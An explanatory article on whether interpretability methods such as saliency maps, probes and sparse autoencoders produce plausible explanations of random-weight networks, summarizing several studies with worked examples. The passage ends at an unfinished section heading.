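# What it means when interpretability tools find explanations in random neural networks

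## The random-network test and what counts as failing it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are useful, so whatever a network has learned is in its weights.

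In the random-network test, researchers take an interpretability method used on trained networks and run it on a network with random weights. The network may be untrained, or a researcher may have replaced its trained weights with noise. Either way it has learned nothing, so one would expect the method to return no meaningful explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study of a dead fish, lists five families of method, including saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, for which researchers have reported plausible-looking explanations of random networks.

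An interpretability method that finds explanations in a random network may be broken, but that depends on what the method was meant to provide and which results were the same for the random and trained networks.

### What the tools produce

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector, or activation. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often a few thousand.

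A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of the input matters for the output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for "bird" on the image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for every pixel, how much the bird score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined this version along with several refinements of it, some of which multiply the gradient by the image itself or throw away its negative parts.

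A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe works on sentences it has not seen, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information. *The Dead Salmons* paper includes a small demonstration with a version of BERT, a Google language model, that had entirely random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still distinguished positive sentences from negative ones with some success.

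Sparse autoencoders rest on an idea about how networks store information. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could store more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It works when the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

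*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane, with directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other, so any two directions have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is twice the first direction, and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU) gives 2, 0, 0, which matches the strengths of all three features exactly, even though the activation has only two dimensions. If two features are active at strength 2, the same procedure picks out the correct pair but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish this input from one with no features at all. Packing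 features this way therefore causes little error as long as they are rarely active together.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing when nobody knows the directions in advance. It is a small extra network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

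Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, the column $d_j$ is that latent's direction, and the set of all the directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, which grows with the total size of the entries in $z$ and so pushes most of them to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, 32 for every dimension of the layer, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average activation.

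The hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature that a person could name. Nobody is going to read through 73,728 latents, so language models do the naming. A model looks at passages where a latent is strongly active and writes a description, say "words for family members". The auto-interpretability score then measures how well a model armed with this description can predict where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to do it:

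- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent is active.

For detection and fuzzing the result is usually an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

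The score depends only on the text and the latent's activations, so it would be the same even if the network made no use of the latent's direction. In a random-network test, the researcher trains a new SAE on the random network's activations, so the SAE has learned from data even though the network has not. A probe is also trained on the activations, whereas a gradient map involves no fitting.

### Different explanations, equal scores

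People run two kinds of comparison under the name of a random-network test.

A content test checks whether the explanation changes when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues computed saliency maps for the same images before and after replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones. When they measured how similar the two sets were, they found that some kinds of map hardly changed.

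A quality test checks whether explanations from a random network score as well as those from a trained one. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on trained and random language models and found that the scores were close in many settings. This comparison does not require the two SAEs to learn similar dictionaries, and close scores are not evidence that they did.

A working tool should produce explanations of equal quality but different content for a trained network and a random one. For example, the network $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which Adebayo and colleagues use as an illustration, has the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ as its gradient map. If the trained version has weights (3, 1) and the random version has weights (−1, 2), the two maps are different, and each is correct about its own network. Both maps also get a perfect score if quality is measured by how accurately they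 predict the change in the output when the inputs change slightly. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the method ignores the weights, even though each map consists entirely of its network's weights.

The same thing can happen with SAEs. Suppose the activations of network B are those of network A after a fixed rotation $Q$, so that $x_B = Qx_A$. We can adapt an SAE that fits A to B by applying $Q^{-1}$ before its encoder and $Q$ to its decoder's output. Every latent is then active on the same inputs and to the same degree as before, and the reconstruction error is unchanged. Explained variance, sparsity and auto-interpretability score are therefore identical, but the dictionary directions may be completely different. Although a random language model is not a rotated copy of a trained one, the example shows that the same scores don't imply that the tool would have produced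 the same explanation for any network.

Passing the test doesn't show that a method explains the network, either. A program could use a network's weights as the seed for a picture of random noise. It would pass any content test, because new weights produce a new picture, but it would explain nothing. Some uses require a method to be sensitive to the weights, but that sensitivity alone doesn't make the method a good choice for any use.

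The two kinds of failure have different consequences. If a saliency map stays the same after someone destroys everything the network learned, the tool is unsuitable for finding faults in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still be informative about the architecture, the fixed wiring that the trained and random networks share. If an SAE's score stays the same, the score is no evidence that the SAE has found anything learned, but it doesn't show that the SAE is bad either.

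Quality tests do sometimes separate the two networks. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues summarize, trained SAEs on a network that had learned to predict chess moves, then tried to reconstruct the board position from the latents. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, while dictionaries from a random network of the same design scored 0.01. The scores differed because this test checks the latents against something outside the activations, the actual positions of the pieces. An auto-interpretability score has no such reference, so a latent can score well by following any pattern that a language model can put into words.

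A related experiment keeps the network trained and randomizes part of the tool instead. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, or whose encoder stayed random throughout, and several common scores dropped only slightly. This tests the quality of the SAE's own training, but it is relevant to the same worry because it also helps show how much a good score depends on anything having been learned.

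### What a random network still has

A random network is random only in how its weights were chosen. The weights then stay fixed, so the network is a function like any other. The same input always produces the same activations, and similar inputs usually produce similar activations.

The inputs to a random network still have structure. In English text some words are common and most are rare, and words about cooking turn up near other words about cooking. When the word "dog" enters a random language model, the same vector goes in each time, and the random multiplications that follow do not erase that consistency. So even in a network that has learned nothing about dogs, an interpretability tool can find a latent that is active on "dog" and little else. The description "the word dog" would be accurate for that latent and would rightly score high.

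In their chess experiments, Shi and colleagues report that probes on a randomly initialized network reached 0.89 at detecting whether a player still had the right to castle. The probes could do this without the network having learned the rules of chess, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the written transcript, both of which are present in the input.

The architecture also contributes something. A network that slides one small filter over an image processes every patch the same way, whatever numbers are in the filter. Adebayo and colleagues note that other researchers had already found untrained image networks surprisingly useful as a starting point for classification.

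Statisticians would call the random network a null model: a system built to lack the thing a method looks for, which shows what the method returns when that thing is absent. A random network lacks learned computation, meaning processing that results from training, but its inputs and wiring still give it plenty of structure. Whether an explanation of it is a false alarm therefore depends on the claim being made. For example, it may be true that a latent in a random network is active on the word "dog", but it is false that the network has learned a concept of dogs.

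Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received fresh random noise every time it appeared, so "dog" no longer had a constant vector. This removes the regularity in the input that random weights would otherwise pass along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other null models, such as randomizing one block of a trained network or using a network from partway through training.

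### Three readings

There are three main ways to read the fact that random networks yield good-looking explanations.

1. The tools are unreliable. A method that produces a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing would produce one for almost anything, so its explanations of trained networks deserve little trust.
2. The tools are correctly finding structure that random networks have. Regularities in the input survive random weights, or the architecture creates some of its own, and a method that detects them has made no mistake.
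3. The scores, and the claims that researchers build on them, are at fault. A high score shows that a pattern is easy to describe or to read off, and people have treated it as a sign that the network learned to compute something.

These can all be true at once, of different tools or of the same one. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the plain gradient passed and some more elaborate gradient-based methods failed, so the results don't support a single conclusion about saliency maps as a class. Heap and colleagues grant that SAEs on a random network "might faithfully interpret this simple, inherent computation", and blame the evaluation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite both results as calling the methods into question. They list as an open problem the underlying question of which structures in a network's activations are surface patterns in the input data,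 which reveal how the model processes that data, and which come more from the researchers' own minds.

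## What sparse autoencoders find in random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested how much SAE scores depend on training by running trained and random versions of the same language models through the same pipeline, in a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of openly released networks.

Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth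 layer of Pythia-6.9B.

The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latent values for each input, in this case 32. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096-dimensional activations, so an SAE for one of its layers had 262,144 latents. The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages.

### Five versions of each network

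Each model came in five versions, which differ in what they keep from training.

- The trained network is the ordinary model.
- The re-randomized network with trained embeddings has new random numbers in all its layers. Heap and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. The embedding and unembedding matrices stay as training left them.
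- The fully re-randomized network has random embeddings too. All it keeps from training is the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and so the typical size of the weights.
- The step-0 network has the weights that Pythia started from, which its developers published. It keeps nothing from training.
- The control has all the trained weights, but each token enters as fresh random noise every time it appears.

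Comparing the versions can show what SAE performance depends on. If SAEs did well on the network with trained embeddings but badly on the fully re-randomized one, the learned word vectors would explain the difference. If they did well on the fully re-randomized network but badly on the step-0 network, the likely reason would be the size of the weights.

The control is a trained network given meaningless input, not another random network. Heap and colleagues expected its scores to be at the level of guessing, so they used it as the bottom of the scale when judging how close the random networks came to the trained network with normal input.

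### From latents to scores

Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to write the descriptions and do the judging.

One of the published latents comes from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, in the re-randomized version with trained embeddings. It is active on the word "small", as in a passage about separate areas for large and small dogs. Llama described it as adjectives of size, or nouns for things whose size the text describes. In fuzzing, marks around "small" are correct, and marks around "area" are wrong. The description is too broad, since the latent is active on one word and not on size words in general, but it is accurate enough to make most of these judgments correctly.

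In detection, Llama classifies whole passages, and the same description could lead it to wrongly predict that the latent activates on a passage about a huge dog.

Both methods test only whether a latent is active, not how strongly, so a description that fits the strongest cases can score well even if it gives no information about activation strength.

### How close the scores were

At every model size, the fuzzing scores of trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those of the control. Detection scores showed the same pattern.

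The paper lists individual fuzzing scores for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Averaging them gives an AUROC of 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for both re-randomized networks, 0.84 for the step-0 network and 0.49 for the control. With so few latents, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The gap between the control and the other four versions is meaningful, because 0.49 is about what guessing would give.

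Scores tended to fall from the early layers to the late ones in the three smallest models, but showed no overall decline in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B, it was the trained network whose scores dropped in the later layers. Larger models scored higher in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE's latents are more specific, and so easier to describe, because each one accounts for less of the input.

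Explained variance and cosine similarity were also often far lower for the control than for the other four versions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the rebuilt activation's direction matches the original's, with 1 being an exact match. The control's reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other versions shrank. The control was probably harder to reconstruct because random noise has no recurring patterns, so 32 latents can't capture much of it. A random network that receives ordinary text evidently produces activations with many recurring patterns.

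The re-randomized networks resembled the trained one more than the step-0 network did, most visibly in the total size of the latent activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, which their re-randomization was designed to preserve. Using a network's initial weights as the random baseline therefore mixes the loss of what the network learned with a change in the scale of its activations.

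A fourth measure, loss recovered, can't be used for the comparison at all. To compute it, a researcher runs the network three times and records its loss, a number that is larger the worse the network predicts the next token. The first run uses the network's own activations (loss $L$), the second puts the SAE's reconstructions in their place ($L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$), and the third replaces them with zeros ($L_0$). In the usual definition,

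$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

Suppose the loss is 3 with the original activations, 3.4 with the SAE's reconstruction and 11 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.4 and zeros raise it by 8, so the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. A random network predicts about as badly with its own activations as with zeros, so the denominator, which is the difference between those two losses, is close to zero and the fraction is meaningless. Heap and colleagues therefore treat this measure as valid only for the trained network, where their SAEs performed about as well as others in the literature. It is also the only one of their measures that depends on the network's output.

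### Robustness and limits

Heap and colleagues got qualitatively the same results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M when they trained the SAEs on one billion tokens, ten times the original number. On Pythia-160M, they varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128 and used 16 or 32 active latents. The measures remained stable, and the different versions of the network kept the same order. These results are evidence against the worry that the SAEs were undertrained and that better ones would have separated the networks.

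They also deliberately trained poor SAEs for Pythia-1B, with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but the auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the full-sized SAEs. So an SAE's latents can be easy to describe even when it reconstructs the activations poorly.

When the SAEs for Pythia-1B were trained on only one million tokens, their auto-interpretability scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell steeply with depth. The fuzzing score can therefore fall for reasons other than meaningless input, such as too little training data.

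Most of these checks are on small models, and only Pythia-70M has five runs with different random seeds, which show how much the measures vary by chance. This is probably because larger models take much longer to run. On the single graphics processor that Heap and colleagues used, one version of Pythia-70M took about an hour and one version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one family of models on one dataset, and that a single language model wrote all the descriptions. They claim that a high average score does not show that the latents behind it are interesting. They say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what a trained network has beyond a random one, which is a narrower position than in the paper's first version.

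### Latents that are active on one token

Many SAE latents activate on only one token or a handful. Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks would yield mostly these simple latents, while trained networks would also yield more abstract ones. To check, they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over the vocabulary.

The calculation uses the passages in which the latent is most active, the same ones that Llama read to write its description. For each token type $t$ in the vocabulary, one adds up the latent's activation on every occurrence of $t$, then divides by the latent's total activation to get a share $p_t$. The entropy of these shares is

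$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Two invented latents each have a total activation of 80. The first has 76 on "small" and 4 on "Small", so the shares are 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.29 bits. The second has 40 on "funeral", 20 on "grave", 10 on "mourning" and 10 on "cemetery", so the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and the entropy is 1.75 bits. A latent active on only one token would have an entropy of zero.

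Entropy doesn't depend on whether the tokens have anything in common. If the second latent were active on "invoice", "purple", "seven" and "although" in the same proportions, its entropy would still be 1.75 bits. High entropy alone is therefore not evidence that a latent represents an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues call entropy an indirect measure.

In trained networks, the entropy rose with depth. In the random networks, it did not rise and was generally lower than in either the trained network or the control. The control had high entropy at every layer because it had no constant token vectors for the latents to match.

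The paper prints only a few individual latents for Pythia-6.9B, but they show the pattern. Each cell in the table is an average over eight latents. The paper doesn't state the unit of its entropies, but the printed values all lie between 0 and 1, so they probably come from a rescaled version of the formula above.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
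|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the trained network's latents are about as narrow as those of the random networks, but in later layers they are broader. Nine of the ten trained latents from layer 12 onward have an entropy above 0.4, while none of the 48 latents from random networks, at any layer, exceeds 0.37.

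The same latents suggest why the average fuzzing score doesn't capture this. At layer 28, a latent from the re-randomized network with trained embeddings is active only on the ampersand. Llama described it correctly, and it scored a perfect 1.000 with an entropy of zero. At the same layer of the trained network, one latent's five printed passages are all about the company Procter & Gamble. Llama described it as short fragments of words, missing the company, and it scored 0.713. The trained latent is surely more interesting, but it was harder to describe and scored lower.

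Some broad latents still score well. One from layer 20 of the trained network is active on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Llama's explanation describes segments of surnames and omits that they all belong to actresses, but the latent still scored 0.900, with an entropy of 0.639. Another, from layer 16, is active on the house numbers in European addresses and scored 0.957.

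Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against fuzzing score for their full samples from several layers of Pythia-6.9B. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent was active on, the worse its description tended to predict its activity. The trained network had a weaker version of this trend and, unlike the random networks, a group of latents that were both broad and well described, like the two above. In the control, the latents were broad and badly described throughout.

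Some of the random latents were active on several largely unrelated tokens. Llama's explanation of one, from layer 12 of the fully re-randomized network, described a set of nouns including "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", followed by an attempt at a common theme. The explanation scored 0.915. A short list of words can be enough to predict well when such a latent is active.

### An earlier comparison on a one-layer network

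*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, applied SAEs to a random language model before Heap and colleagues did. It used a single-layer transformer and made the random version by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of the trained one. The SAEs reconstructed the activity of the 512 neurons inside the layer, where a neuron is one entry of the activation vector.

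For the automated score, Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each latent and then predicted its activation on 60 snippets of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations, which is high when Claude correctly ranks the tokens from weakest to strongest activation. The snippets covered the whole range of a latent's activity, so this test is more demanding than fuzzing, which treats each token as either active or not.

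The random network had a higher median on this score than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues found that the random network's latents fell into two groups. They called a latent "single-token" if the most active token was the same in all 20 of its strongest examples. The random network had more of these than the trained network, and they were purer, since they were active on the same token even in their weakest examples. That makes them trivial to describe, and they got very high scores.

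Among the remaining latents, however, the trained network's scored higher, and the random network's did about as well as the trained network's individual neurons, most of which respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Many of these random latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable kind of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations for them that made much sense. The overall median therefore favoured the random network because it had so many easy latents, and did not show the trained network's advantage on the hard ones.

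This fits what Heap and colleagues later found in much deeper models. The two experiments used different activations and different methods for randomizing the weights and computing the score. In both, however, the random network produced many latents tied to single tokens, and these latents did well on automated scoring.

Two further measures from Bricken and colleagues both favoured the trained network. For one, a team member scored latents out of 14 on how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation he could give, without knowing which network they came from. The random latents again split into two groups, one at zero and one higher, but this time even the higher group scored below the trained latents. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because up to 3 of the 14 points were for effects on the network's output that matched the interpretation, and the random latents got none of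 those.

The other measure tested only the latents' effect on the output. Since the network has only one layer, it is easy to calculate which next tokens a latent's direction makes more likely. A latent that is active on Arabic text, for example, ought to make Arabic characters more likely to come next, and in the trained network one such latent did. Claude received each latent's description and a list of 100 tokens, half strongly promoted by the latent and half chosen at random, and had to decide which ones could plausibly come next. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained network's latents, 53% for that network's neurons, and 50%, the same as guessing, for the random network's latents. The random network's latents did no better than guessing because random output weights create no link between the text that activates a latent and the tokens it promotes.

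## The view that the explanation tools are at fault

The first reading, that the tools are unreliable, rests on the following argument:

1. What a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers removes it.
2. If a method explains what the network learned, its explanation for a given input must change when that learning is removed.
3. Some methods give nearly the same explanation before and after.
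4. Those methods therefore do not explain what the network learned.

Critics of the argument accept its underlying idea, that a method for explaining a model should depend on the model, but they object to how researchers have applied it. Randomization often leaves part of what the network learned in place, which undermines step 1. On some images, the correct explanation may be the same for the trained and randomized networks, which undermines step 2. Similarity scores can also be misleading, which undermines step 3.

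The evidence for step 3 comes mostly from saliency maps. Heap and colleagues do not establish step 3 for SAEs, because they compared scores, and two SAEs with equal scores can have completely different dictionaries.

### Randomizing an image classifier

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input until the whole network is random. Layer-by-layer randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time while the others keep their trained values, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. After each replacement, they computed new maps for the same images and compared them with the originals.

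Their largest experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The cascade went through its blocks of layers in 17 stages. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothes. One was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The other was fully connected, so each neuron received input from every neuron in the previous layer.

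They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two rankings, with or without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To find the typical score for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and the average was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

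The plain gradient map and the Grad-CAM map both changed as the randomization proceeded. Grad-CAM marks the regions where activity in the last convolutional layer raises the class score. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that produces much sharper pictures, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also hardly changed.

In the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks could only do this by memorizing the examples, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Unlike a network with random weights, such a network has learned something, but not how images relate to labels. A map that reflects that relation should therefore change when the labels are shuffled. Adebayo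 and colleagues concluded that some methods depended on neither the weights nor the labels.

Their most striking picture shows an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one are almost impossible to tell apart. However, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) got different maps for guided backpropagation when they repeated the cascade in *When Explanations Lie*, and they confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The claim that guided backpropagation survives the randomization of a whole network is therefore doubtful, although it did survive the randomization of the last layer in their experiment.

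### Maps that resemble edge drawings

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no neural network, yet its pictures looked very similar to those of the methods that failed. Most edges in a photograph of a bird are on the bird, so a viewer who knows that the network classified the image as a bird can easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation.

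Looking at more maps doesn't solve this problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people can't tell whether an odd-looking map comes from a faulty explanation or a faulty model. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because a bad method can produce one even when the model is relying on something else.

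A very small network is enough to produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed one that slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero with a ReLU, and adds up everything that remains. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result at position $(i,j)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

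In a patch of plain sky, all the $a$ values are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient is different there. The outline therefore shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random, with both the plain gradient and the more elaborate methods.

Some methods add the image to the map more directly. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the image. If the network is a weighted sum of the pixels with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, but the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the input. When the image is a digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero and gets zero importance whatever the weights are, so the map always has the shape of the digit.

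Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a later finding that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the importance values and fails if it drops them. This is an objection to step 3, because a comparison without signs treats a pixel as unchanged even when it counts in favour of a class in one map and against it in the other.

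### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel derived the insensitivity of guided backpropagation from the method's own rule in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018).

To compute a gradient, one starts from the class score and works backwards through the layers. Take a neuron whose input was $y$, and suppose the gradient arriving from above is $R$. If the neuron was inactive ($y \le 0$), a ReLU blocks the gradient. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if it is negative:

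$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R.$$

This second condition causes both the crisp pictures and the failure. In a random network with one layer of filters and an output layer, a filter $w_i$ is active on an image patch $p$ if $w_i\cdot p$ is positive, and it influences the class score through an output weight $v_i$. The gradient map for the patch is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over the active filters. The guided map is the same sum without the filters whose $v_i$ is negative.

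For example, let the patch have two pixels with values (1, 0), and let the active filters be (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with output weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. The gradient map is

(1, 2) − (1, −2) − (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (0, 2),

which doesn't resemble the patch. The guided map keeps only the filters with positive weights and gives (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1), which is close to the direction of the patch. Now reverse all the output weights, as if asking about a class with exactly the opposite evidence. The gradient map becomes (0, −2), its own negative. The guided map becomes (1, −2) + (2, 1) = (3, −1), which still looks like the patch.

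The reason is that every active filter points at least slightly towards the patch, since that is what makes it active. The filters also point sideways, but in random directions, so their sideways parts tend to cancel. When all the output weights in the sum are positive, the part that the filters have in common remains. If the weights and filters are independent and come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter to the guided map is

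$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot p>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

This is a positive multiple of the patch and contains no information about the class. For the plain gradient, the first factor is $\mathbb{E}[v]=0$, so the common part is zero and only noise remains. Nie and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation on such a network approximately returns the input image if there are enough filters.

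A convolutional network can realistically have enough filters because each one covers only a few pixels. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand 3×3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 on colour images. In a fully connected network, each neuron's weights cover the whole image, so there are far too many sideways directions to average out. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a reduced image, such a network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

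Training changes the map somewhat, because the learned filters determine which patches remain visible. These filters no longer point in all directions, and those in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph on a random version of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, but only parts of the photograph on the trained version, an effect they call partial image recovery.

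The later layers contribute almost nothing to the guided backpropagation map. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map looked the same whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but left the guided map almost the same.

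### When the correct maps could be alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to step 2. The only thing in an MNIST image is the digit, so the outputs of both a trained network and a random one can depend only on the digit. A correct map might therefore highlight the digit in both cases, and then we couldn't judge the method by how similar the two maps are. They suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where most photographs have one object in the middle.

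They describe the task as a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The task determines what the trained network is like and also which images the researcher runs the method on. Their remedy is to compare the trained and random networks over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test includes only natural tasks such as recognizing digits. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew what the correct map should look like.

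In one task, half of the digits had their lower half deleted, and the network had to identify which ones. On an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map for this network was clearly different from the map for a random network. In another task, some digits had a rectangle or a circle drawn next to them. One network was trained to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object that each network was trained to identify.

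They also paired small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of classes such as espresso and banana and the other from a group such as baboon and payphone. A network trained to name the item from the first group reached about 77% accuracy. When an espresso was paired with a baboon, this network's guided map covered only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from an ImageNet network not trained on the pairs covered both.

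These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network's weights, but they are compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because on that theory the learned filters determine which patches get through. A network that never needs to recognize baboons could learn to suppress them in its convolutional layers. The theory predicts that guided backpropagation can't show why one network chose one class over another. None of these tasks tests that prediction, because each map explains a different network or a single answer. A more telling test would take one network that recognizes both espressos and baboons, give it a picture of both, and compute a map for each class.

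Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the condition "may be too weak" to separate the many existing methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation meet it when the task is suitable. They don't recommend guided backpropagation.

### Relevance rules that lose the class

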